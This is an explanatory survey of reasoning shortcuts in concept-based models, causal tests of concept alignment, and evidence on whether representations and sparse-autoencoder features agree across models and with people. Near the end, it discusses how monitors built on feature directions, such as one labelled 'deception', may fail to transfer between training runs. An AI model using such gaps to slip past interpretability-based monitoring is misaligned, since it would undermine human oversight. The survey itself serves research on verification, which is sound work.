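A deterministic extractor always reports the same situation in the same way. Since each of the four situations could have any of four reports, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to relabel them. For the car to act correctly, the extractor must report "neither" when the road is clear. In each of the other three situations, it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, because all of these lead to "stop". So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 relabellings give the right action every time. One has the intended meaning, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

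More data of the same kind can't narrow these down, because all 27 already agree with every possible training example. The number rises to 36 if the training set never shows a pedestrian and a red light together, because the car can then report anything in that situation. In nine of these, the car reports "neither" and drives on.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, that a shortcut is harmless to someone who only wants the car to follow this one rule. It causes problems when someone uses the concepts for another purpose. A car with the first shortcut stops for a child and displays "red light" as its reason. If an engineer used its extractor to define "pedestrian" for formal verification, the proof would be about something other than pedestrians.

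A shortcut can become deadly when the extractor is used with a new rule. Suppose the same extractor is used in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. With either shortcut, the extractor labels a lone pedestrian as a red light, and the ambulance drives on. Of the 27 relabellings, 15 make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian in at least one situation. Another eight only make it stop needlessly at red lights. The remaining four, including the intended one, always give the right action.

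### Conditions that leave only the intended meaning

To state the general result, let g be the true values of the concepts, α(g) the values that the extractor reports, and β the rule that turns concept values into an output. A relabelling α fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the data.

The number of deterministic shortcuts is the number of relabellings that fit, not counting the intended one. If it is zero, every model that fits the outputs as well as possible reports the true concepts, provided three conditions hold. Each input must have definite concept values, and each list of values must lead to a single output. The third condition, *extremality*, is that a model that divides its probability between a report that means "stop" and one that means "go" must be less certain of its action than it would be with the more decisive report alone. Rules built on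 probabilistic logic meet this condition, but some other ways of softening a rule don't.

The theorem assumes that the model uses the same list of concepts as the process that produced the data. It shows when a name gets the right meaning within that shared list, but does not show whether the list is shared.

In the car example, one can count what each addition to the training achieves.

| Addition to the rule about stopping | Relabellings that still fit |
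|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Concept labels for scenes with only a pedestrian | 9 |
| A requirement that different situations get different reports | 6 |
| The ambulance rule | 4 |
| The ambulance rule and a rule that depends only on red lights | 1 |
| Concept labels for all three kinds of scene where the car must stop | 1 |
| An extractor whose report on each concept can depend only on that concept | 1 |

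In the third row, the model is trained to reconstruct its input from the concepts, which is impossible if two different situations produce the same concepts. This removes the first shortcut but not the second, which only swaps the names. The method in the last row needs no labels, but someone building that extractor for street scenes must first separate the pedestrians from the traffic lights. The information about which is which then comes from hand-drawn boxes or a second network, which the overview mentions for this step.

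A rule that gives a different output for every list of concept values also removes all shortcuts if the data cover every case, because each output then identifies the concepts. For inputs made of several similar parts, such as two handwritten digits, a weaker condition is enough. In a result reported in the overview, Wang and colleagues assume that one network reads each of k parts separately and that the rule gives different outputs for (c, c, …) and (c′, c′, …) whenever c and c′ differ. Addition meets this condition, since 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 have different sums. As the output error approaches zero, the concept error is then at most proportional to its k-th root. With two digits, an output error of 1 percent allows a concept error of roughly a constant times 10 percent.

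Developers can check for shortcuts before training. One tool estimates how many there are from the rule and the available labels. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the one between pedestrians and red lights, and offers a procedure for checking whether only one assignment of meanings is possible. Breaking the obvious symmetry may not remove every shortcut. The ambulance rule treats the two concepts differently but still leaves three shortcuts, all of which confuse "pedestrian" with "both".

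### What labels and extra tasks achieve in practice

A shortcut could exist without any network learning it, so Marconato and colleagues trained networks with three methods of building in a rule. DeepProbLog (DPL) derives the output with probabilistic logic, the semantic loss (SL) penalises concepts and outputs that break the rule, and logic tensor networks (LTN) use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true.

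In one experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on every pair of handwritten digits to predict the sum. Among 30 networks per method that fitted the task almost perfectly, 96.7 percent had learned a shortcut with DPL, 82.9 percent with SL and 100 percent with LTN. No networks learned a shortcut when they had to process each digit separately.

Separate processing stopped working when the data had gaps. In the next experiment, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. A network can then exchange even digits for odd ones and still get the sums right. For example, 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 both equal 12. Another experiment trained the network on only three pairs, using their sums, their products or both. The table gives the F1 score for the concepts, out of 100, which combines how many of the network's reports are correct with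 how many true cases it finds.

| Training | DPL | SL | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs: sums | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 16 pairs: sums and concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| 16 pairs: sums, concept labels and a penalty for using few concepts | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| 3 pairs: sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 pairs: products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| 3 pairs: sums and products | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The extra task worked for every method, while concept labels worked only with the penalty and even then did little for SL. On the 16 pairs, SL scored 99.3 on sums but 0.2 on concepts, so its accuracy on the sums did not reveal the problem.

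The last experiment used real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four actions. Adding concept labels raised DPL's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 and lowered its action score slightly, from 71.4 to 68.2. A network that learned its concepts only from labels scored 60.3 for concepts, so most of the remaining error probably has causes other than shortcuts. Some of the labels were poor, especially those that matter for turning left.

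### When the model also learns the rule

An ordinary concept bottleneck model learns the weights of its second part from data instead of using a fixed rule, which leaves more room for error. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call a solution a *joint reasoning shortcut* if it fits the data but its concepts, its rule or both are wrong.

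A solution has the *intended semantics* if its concepts match the true ones after reordering and reversible changes to each one, and its rule undoes those changes. The definition allows these differences because a person with some labelled examples can identify and correct them. For example, if a model calls pedestrians "concept 2" and records their absence as 1, the person can work this out and rename the concept. In the car example, 216 combinations of a relabelling and a learned rule always give the right action. Eight of them have the intended semantics and the other 208 are joint shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts when the rule is fixed.

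One example is a model that predicts whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are (even, even), (odd, odd) and (odd, even). The model can reduce each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtract the second from the first, which gives the right answers of 0, 0 and 1. This rule is simpler than addition, but when an even digit comes before an odd one, it gives −1 instead of 1. In experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, remedies that work when the rule is fixed often failed when the model had to learn it. Even if the concepts are accurate, the model may still combine them by the wrong rule.

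### A causal test of whether a name fits

A score can be accurate on labelled photographs and still respond to the wrong thing, like a probe for full mugs that detects steam. Marconato and colleagues define alignment by what happens when someone changes one property of a scene and leaves the others alone. Let the G's be the properties that a person understands, and let M_j be one of the machine's concepts. The machine's concepts are *aligned* with the person's if each can be written as

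M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

where π(j) picks out one human concept for each machine concept, and N_j is independent noise. Every human concept in question must have at least one counterpart. There are two further requirements:

- While G_π(j) stays fixed, M_j must not respond to forced changes in anything else.
- On average over the noise, M_j must always rise or always fall as G_π(j) increases.

To test the first requirement, an engineer could take a scene without a red light and add a pedestrian. Suppose the "red light" score rises from 0.05 to 0.9. If a fifth of scenes have pedestrians, the average score without a red light is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22. The score with a pedestrian is furthest from that average, differing by 0.68. For an aligned concept, the largest difference would be 0. Marconato and colleagues use a measure of this kind, averaged over the concept's values. Both shortcuts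 in the driving table would fail the test.

They also prove that a concept containing no information about the other properties can't leak, so alignment is a single standard that rules out both problems. But alignment may hold only for familiar inputs. The extractor that learned shape and size from centred images could be aligned on those images and still leak near the edges. The test also covers only the properties someone thinks to change.

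Alignment is always with a particular person. Marconato and colleagues note that "intraepithelial" may be an essential concept for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. A person's concepts also may not be causes of what they see. For example, an apple looks ripe because of biological processes that few people understand, but people still find the concept of "redness" useful.

### Signs of a missing concept

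Sometimes the named concepts are right but the list is too short. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for signs of this in how the known concepts relate to a model's other features. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other, but a diver who descends into the ocean gets closer to both. The two distances don't make sense together without the missing concept of depth.

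Their test takes two known concepts and one unnamed direction that a sparse autoencoder has found in the model's representations. Let Z₁₂ be the similarity between the known concepts, and S₁₃ and S₂₃ their similarities to the unnamed direction, all between −1 and 1. The triplet is *frustrated* if

sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁₃ × S₂₃).

If two concepts oppose each other, we would expect a third to go with one of them and against the other. Depth goes against both distances, so S₁₃ × S₂₃ is positive while Z₁₂ is negative, and the signs disagree. This disagreement suggests that the known concepts leave something out. It doesn't make the three relations impossible, since three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another if the correlations are weak enough. The strength of the frustration is the largest size of S₁₃ × S₂₃ across directions.

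The result depends on how one measures similarity. The ordinary, Euclidean measure is cosine similarity. Parisini and colleagues prefer a *task-aligned* measure, which gives more weight to directions that change a classifier's prediction. They train a separate classifier on the task, calculate how sensitive its output is to each direction, and average over inputs where its prediction is uncertain. The averaging is essential because the prediction at any single input is sensitive to only one direction, so the signs could never disagree.

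To compare the two measures, they simulated a treasure hunt in which a model predicts whether a treasure lies within a certain distance. The model received the treasure's distance from each pole but not its depth. On a round Earth, greater depth shortens both distances, while on a flat one it affects neither. In 50 simulations of each geometry, frustration was significantly higher on the round Earth under the task-aligned measure (p = 0.0054) but did not differ significantly under the Euclidean measure (p = 0.118).

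In 600 further simulated datasets, frustration, where hidden concepts contradict the relations among known ones, made concept bottleneck models less accurate and their concept scores worse. An unrestricted classifier did equally well whether the hidden concepts contradicted or reinforced those relations, so the contradiction did not make the task itself harder.

Parisini and colleagues then ran two tasks on real data. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the hidden concept was sentiment intensity, which correlates positively with both. The second was telling gulls from terns in photographs. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the hidden concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the hidden concept to the model reduced the task-aligned frustration between the known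 concepts (p = 0.0488) but did not significantly change the Euclidean measure.

This evidence is modest. Both p-values are just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and they come from ten training runs whose data overlap. The researchers also chose triplets that they already knew to be frustrated. The results show that the signal weakens when a known gap is filled, but they don't yet show that it can help people find a concept nobody has thought of. The test would also miss some wrong names. It treats the two known concepts alike, so a model that had swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" would get the same result as one that had them right.

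### Cheaper labels and useful doubt

Several newer methods try to learn good concepts without labelling everything. One anchors each concept to a *prototype*, the average representation of a few labelled examples. The extractor outputs whichever concept has the nearest prototype. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) prove that if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's representations, one labelled example of each reduces the number of shortcuts as much as labelling everything would. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, both prototypes and full concept labels prevented all shortcuts in tasks with digits and simple shapes, but not in the driving task.

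Another method takes its concepts from what a network has already learned. In work described by MIT, De Santis and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a trained vision model. A multimodal language model names each feature and marks which images show it. The researchers then train a bottleneck on these labels and limit it to five concepts per prediction, partly to reduce leakage. In tests on bird species and skin lesions, it was more accurate than other concept bottleneck models but less accurate than models without a bottleneck, and the leakage problem remains unsolved.

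This makes the concepts more likely to suit the task, but their names now depend on the language model's judgement. The overview cites findings that such models can fail to identify some basic visual concepts.

If shortcuts remain, a model can at least be uncertain about the concepts they affect. A method called *bears* trains several extractors, usually 5 to 10, pushes them toward different solutions, and averages their reports. If all 27 solutions for the car had equal weight, the average for a scene with only a pedestrian would be 67 percent for "pedestrian" and 67 percent for "red light", since each concept appears in two of the three possible reports. For a clear road, both would be 0. The car would still stop whenever it should, and its developers could see that they should label pedestrians and red lights first.

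## How far the representations of different models agree

Someone who has carefully checked a concept in one model would like to reuse that work in others. Mangal and colleagues rely on such reuse when they translate ResNet18's representations into CLIP's. If capable models all came to represent the world in the same way, a single translation between human and model features would work for all of them.

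Researchers disagree about how similar the representations of different models are, partly because they measure similarity in different ways. Common measures can give conflicting results even for two networks that differ only in their random starting weights (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, 2021).

### How to measure agreement

To compare two models, researchers run the same n inputs through both. They put one model's activations in a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each activation, and the other's in a table Y. They then subtract each column's average. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, propose *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), whose linear version is

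CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is proportional to the covariance between one activation in Y and one in X, so the score is high when the two models' activations vary together. The score is 1 if both models give the same similarities between inputs, apart from an overall scale, and 0 if no activation in one correlates with any in the other.

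*Nearest-neighbour overlap* compares two models only by which inputs are close together in each. For each input, it takes the k closest inputs in each model and computes the share that appears in both lists. The score is the average of this share over all inputs. With k = 3, if the closest images to a photograph of a truck are a van, a bus and a tractor in one model and a van, a bus and a ship in the other, the overlap for that photograph is 2/3.

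One can also fit a linear map from Y to X and report its R², as Moayeri and colleagues did for CLIP. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) fits maps on both sides. It finds the weighted sum of X's activations and the weighted sum of Y's that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on. It then averages the correlations or their squares.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same |
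|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotating either representation, or multiplying all of it by one number |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Anything that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours the same |
| R² of a linear map from Y to X | Any reversible linear change to Y, but only rotation and uniform scaling of X |
| CCA | Any reversible linear change to either representation |

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity measure that ignores all reversible linear changes gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent activations as inputs. This limits the measure's use even for guarantees that need only a linear translation between models, for which it seems ideal. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 independent activations, a linear map can turn one model's activations on those inputs into any other model's, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the representations agree.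 A fitted map is informative only if there are many more inputs than activations, or if it also works on new inputs.

Two models can have perfect nearest-neighbour overlap even when no linear map between them fits well. Suppose one model places images of two ships at 0 and 1 on a line, two trucks at 10 and 11, and two horses at 20 and 21. A second model swaps the positions of the ships and the trucks. Each image has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1, but the best linear map between them has an R² of 0.25.

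### What a high score can hide

CKA gives much more weight to features that vary a lot. Suppose model X has two uncorrelated features, brightness with a variance of 100 and "pedestrian" with a variance of 1. Model Y has the same brightness feature, but unrelated noise with a variance of 1 in place of "pedestrian". The only covariance between the two models is the 100 for brightness, so

CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × √(100² + 1²)) = 10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999

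The score is almost perfect even though model Y has no information about pedestrians, because brightness counts 10,000 times as much as "pedestrian" here. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves the general rule behind this weighting, which is that the effect of disturbing one direction grows with the square of its variance.

A feature with a variance of 1 can still be strong when it appears. If "pedestrian" is 10 in one image out of a hundred and 0 in the others, its variance is 0.99, but in that one image it is as large as a typical change in brightness. Its variance is low only because it is rare, and many features that matter for safety are rare. A high CKA score therefore can't support a guarantee about a rare or weak feature.

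The other measures do better in this example, though some only slightly. The best linear map from Y to X explains 100/101 of the variance, for an R² of 0.99. The average squared correlation in CCA is 0.5, because one feature matches perfectly and the other doesn't match at all.

CKA can also be low when no feature is missing. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower the score between otherwise identical representations. If model X has only a "pedestrian" feature with a variance of 1, and model Y has the same feature plus unrelated noise with a variance of 100, the score is about 0.01, even though one could read "pedestrian" from either model.

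### When equal predictions imply a linear map

One might hope to settle the matter by theory, since models that make the same predictions seem likely to represent their inputs in similar ways. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove this for a large family of models that includes most language models and classifiers. Such a model turns a text x into a list f(x) of M numbers at its final layer. It also has a list g(y) for each possible next token y, and the probability of y is proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)). For any two tokens a and b, it follows that

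ln[P(a|x) / P(b|x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b))

Suppose a second model, with lists f′ and g′ of the same length, gives every token the same probability after every text. Then f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)). M pairs of tokens give M such equations. If the rows of a matrix L are the differences g(a) − g(b), and those of L′ are the differences g′(a) − g′(b), the equations become

L f(x) = L′ f′(x), so f(x) = L⁻¹L′ f′(x)

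The matrix L⁻¹L′ is the same for every text, so it is an exact linear translation. The proof requires L and L′ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the *diversity condition*. This condition requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily have enough. For example, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has M = 768 and about 50,000 tokens. A classifier with ten classes has enough only if its final representation has nine numbers or fewer.

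The theorem covers only the final layer, which limits its use for probes, which are often applied to the middle layers. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the final layers were more closely related by linear maps than three earlier layers were.

Real models also never make exactly the same predictions, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee similar representations. They measure the difference between predictions by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probabilities to the second's, weighted by the first model's. For any positive limit on this divergence, however small, there are two models within the limit whose representations are far from any linear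 relation.

The proof that models with equal predictions have linearly related representations uses the probability ratios between all tokens, including very unlikely ones. Suppose two models both assign "truck" a probability of 0.999. One assigns 0.0009 to "car" and 0.0001 to "ship", and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 0.002, but the logarithm of the ratio between "car" and "ship" is 2.2 in one model and −2.2 in the other. The linear translation between their representations has to reproduce these logarithms.

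Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models in which each label's vector g(y) has length ρ. The second model uses the same vectors but assigns them to different labels. As ρ grows, both models become more certain of the same answers.

| Length ρ | KL divergence | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Something similar happened with image classifiers. One classifier placed trucks between cars and ships, while another placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. These networks had to compress each image into two numbers, so ordinary networks, which use far more, may agree more closely. In simpler simulated tasks, wider networks learned more similar representations.

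Nielsen and colleagues also prove a positive result, using a stricter distance between predictions. This distance compares how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, so it doesn't neglect unlikely labels. If it is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means unrelated. For M = 768, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065. The trained image classifiers were too far apart for the bound to be informative, even with M = 2.

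### The case for convergence

Theory therefore leaves open whether real models agree. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows. In the analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and models recover the world that casts them.

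Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect the representations of different models to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Some models learn by telling apart pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs that don't. With enough data and capacity, the dot product of two observations' representations becomes

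f(a)·f(b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If dogs and leads appear together eight times as often as chance would predict, their dot product is ln 8 ≈ 2.1 plus the constant. Now suppose every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same dot products, apart from the constant. Their representations would differ only by a rotation and a shift, and every result that allows a linear translation would carry over.

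Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and captions don't match one to one. A caption can't convey everything about a solar eclipse, and a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two kinds of data share limits how far models trained on them can agree.

Huh and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from nearest-neighbour overlap. Among 78 vision models, the ones that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. However, the highest overlap was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

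They also cite work on *model stitching*, in which researchers feed one network's activations into the later layers of another through a simple learned map. Merullo and colleagues found that a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough for the language model to describe images well. This is arguably better evidence than a similarity score that representations can be translated between models, since the second model has to use the translated activations. But the captions could be good even if the map lost some features.

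Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went further and learned translations without any matching examples. They worked with text *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent whole passages. For each pair of models, they had a million embeddings from each, made from different texts. They trained a network to translate between the two sets under three main requirements:

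- Another network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail.
- Translating an embedding into the other space and back should return the original.
- Texts that are similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

A translated embedding counted as correct if the closest of 8,192 real embeddings belonged to the same text. Across 20 combinations of five models, this was true 82 to 100 percent of the time. Six of the combinations were between models with the same underlying architecture, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without any translation. It is remarkable that translation works at all, because the training data does not show which embeddings correspond.

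The translations were much less reliable on texts unlike the Wikipedia text used for training. On medical records, the success rate between models with different architectures ranged from 1 to 60 percent. For one pair, GTR and E5, it fell from 84 percent to 1 percent, yet the average cosine similarity between the translated and correct embeddings barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. This is probably because medical records resemble one another, so a translation can get the general subject right and still be closer to hundreds of wrong records than to the right one. Translations into CLIP, which was also trained on images, succeeded at most 35 percent of the time. The translating network is also non-linear, so even a perfect result would not provide the linear map that Lang and Forré's theorem requires.

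### Corrected scores and larger tests

Some similarity measures give high scores even to unrelated representations. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that standard CKA rises with the number of activations per input even when the data are random. Two tables of independent random numbers, each with n inputs and d activations per input, score roughly d/(n + d), which is about 0.5 when n and d are both 1,024.

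Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that width inflates similarity scores between networks. Depth does too. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers give more chances of a high score by luck. More capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if their representations had nothing in common.

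Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions among the images and repeating the analysis, including the choice of the best layers. They take the level τ that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if that is negative. With τ = 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. After the correction, the representations still agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours. This is a weaker claim than convergence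 on all distances, since representations with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but those with the same neighbours can have different distances. Shared neighbours alone would not give a linear translation, as the swapped ships and trucks illustrate.

Training may make representations less alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports an average CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes much of the similarity between trained models to their common architecture. A CKA of 0.6 is therefore not enough by itself to show that two models have learned the same thing.

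In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question the nearest-neighbour evidence. In a set of only 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. With millions of images, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions that mention the same make of car. They therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections, using the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

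| Neighbours compared | Among 1,024 items | Among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest one | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| The nearest ten | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Picking the same ten items out of 15 million is a demanding test, but pairs of models that both handle text, or both handle images, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 percent of items instead, the agreement between images and text stayed stable. Vision and language models seem to agree about broad categories but organise the details differently.

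Short captions explain only part of this. In a further test with 50,000 labelled photographs, longer captions improved the agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA reached 83 to 92 percent of the level that two vision models reach with each other. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which ranks all pairs of images by distance in each model and correlates the rankings, reached only 51 to 58 percent. Three directions accounted for 80 percent of the weight in CKA, so the higher figure mostly reflects agreement about the broadest differences between images, as with the brightness feature in the example above.

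The upward trend has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the original trend line predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 worse than the average of their agreement scores would have. On two tests closer to predicting text, the trend partly continued. They varied only the language models in this check, so the trend might still continue if vision models improved at the same time.

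The dispute continues. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what models are converging to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions against reading Gröger and colleagues' result as simply a contrast between local and global structure, because their measures also differ in what they compare. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity alone doesn't determine what a representation is about.

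Much of this dispute matters less for a guarantee than it seems to, because even the optimistic results are averages over many inputs, while a verified rule about pedestrians needs one particular feature to be translated correctly. Even between models of the same kind, where agreement is higher, 38 to 65 percent of the nearest neighbours differ. Anyone moving a guarantee from one model to another would have to test whether the features used in the guarantee translate correctly.

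### Whether feature dictionaries repeat

A proof often needs only a list of features, so comparing whole representations may be a stricter test than necessary. A sparse autoencoder is meant to produce such a list, but the list has to reflect the model rather than chance differences in how the autoencoder was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same model and data with different random starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 directions on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features appeared in both runs. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number k of directions active (TopK) were less consistent between runs than those whose training penalises the sum of the directions' activations.

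These figures depend on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a common rule. It pairs the directions in two dictionaries one to one and counts a pair as the same feature if the cosine similarity is above 0.7, both for the directions that detect the feature and for those that rebuild the representation. Two directions can be 45 degrees apart and still pass, so a "shared" feature can differ quite a lot between runs.

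On the other hand, dictionaries can fail the test completely and still contain the same information. Suppose one dictionary has three perpendicular directions a, b and c, and another has

(2a − b + 2c)/3, (2a + 2b − c)/3 and (−a + 2b + 2c)/3

Suppose two dictionaries each contain three perpendicular directions of length 1, and no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other. The dictionaries share no features under a rule that requires a higher similarity for a match. Yet they span the same three-dimensional space, and an exact linear map connects them. A result about linear rewards would still hold after switching dictionaries, but an alarm that monitors a direction in the first dictionary would have no matching feature to monitor in the second.

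Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that different runs can find the same small groups of dimensions but divide them into different features. Features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the representation and predict the next token. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of how a text is written, but they often belonged to these shared groups.

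That is reassuring about most of what a model does, but less so about rare features, because a direction active once in a million tokens has little effect on average even if it matters a great deal on that one token.

Training a sparse autoencoder for longer can make its features more stable, meaning more likely to reappear in another training run. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion tokens of training, about 64 percent of features were stable when 64 directions could be active at once, and about 56 percent when 128 could. With 256, almost none were stable, however long training ran. Developers may not need to train several dictionaries to find the unstable features. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features would reappear, with an AUROC of 0.869, while how often a feature is active predicted this with an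 AUROC of 0.610.

Stability would still not show that the features are the right units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a dictionary could be a complete list of features that can't be split further. They showed that the dictionaries were incomplete by moving directions between dictionaries of different sizes. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, and found that many directions in a large dictionary were combinations of directions from a smaller one. A larger dictionary can therefore add features that a smaller one lacks, but it may also combine features that the smaller one keeps apart.

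Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a representation rather than a list of the features the model uses. Developers could accept this, train one dictionary, and define all their rules in terms of it, so that the rules at least refer to fixed directions. But a proof that no input activates the direction labelled "deception" would depend on how one training run divided up the space, and another run might have put part of the same behaviour under a different label.

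## How far human and model concepts agree

Even if every training run divided a model's representations the same way, a rule about "deception" would protect people only if the direction labeled "deception" matched what people mean by the word. Checking this requires measuring human concepts, and in these measurements people differ both from models and from one another.

### How often two people share a concept

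In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Half judged animals and the other half judged politicians. Each person compared 36 pairs with one target, such as "finch", and answered every question twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88 percent of cases, so they were not guessing.

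Marti and colleagues estimated how many versions of each concept people held, using a statistical model that groups people with similar answers. The model's prior favors few groups. With four people, for example, the prior probability is 1/4 that all four share one concept and 1/24 for any particular division into two pairs. The model separates people only if their answers differ by more than their own inconsistency would explain. In samples of up to 100 people per concept, it found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept.

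How many people hold each version of a concept matters more than how many versions there are. If 80 percent of people hold one version and two others have 10 percent each, the chance that two random people hold the same version is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66 percent. With five equally common versions, it is 20 percent. Marti and colleagues estimate this chance at 14 to 70 percent for the animals and 13 to 33 percent for the politicians.

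In a second experiment, another 1,000 people judged whether each of 105 adjectives applied to an animal or a politician, and their answers gave similar numbers of versions of each concept. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers but disagreed about whether seals are graceful. In the first experiment, participants also guessed how many people would agree with each of their answers. They usually guessed about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave.

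In this study, a "version" of a concept is a pattern of answers. Someone who compares animals by size will answer differently from someone who compares them by ancestry, even if both can recognise a finch. So the results don't show that people misunderstand each other when they talk about finches.

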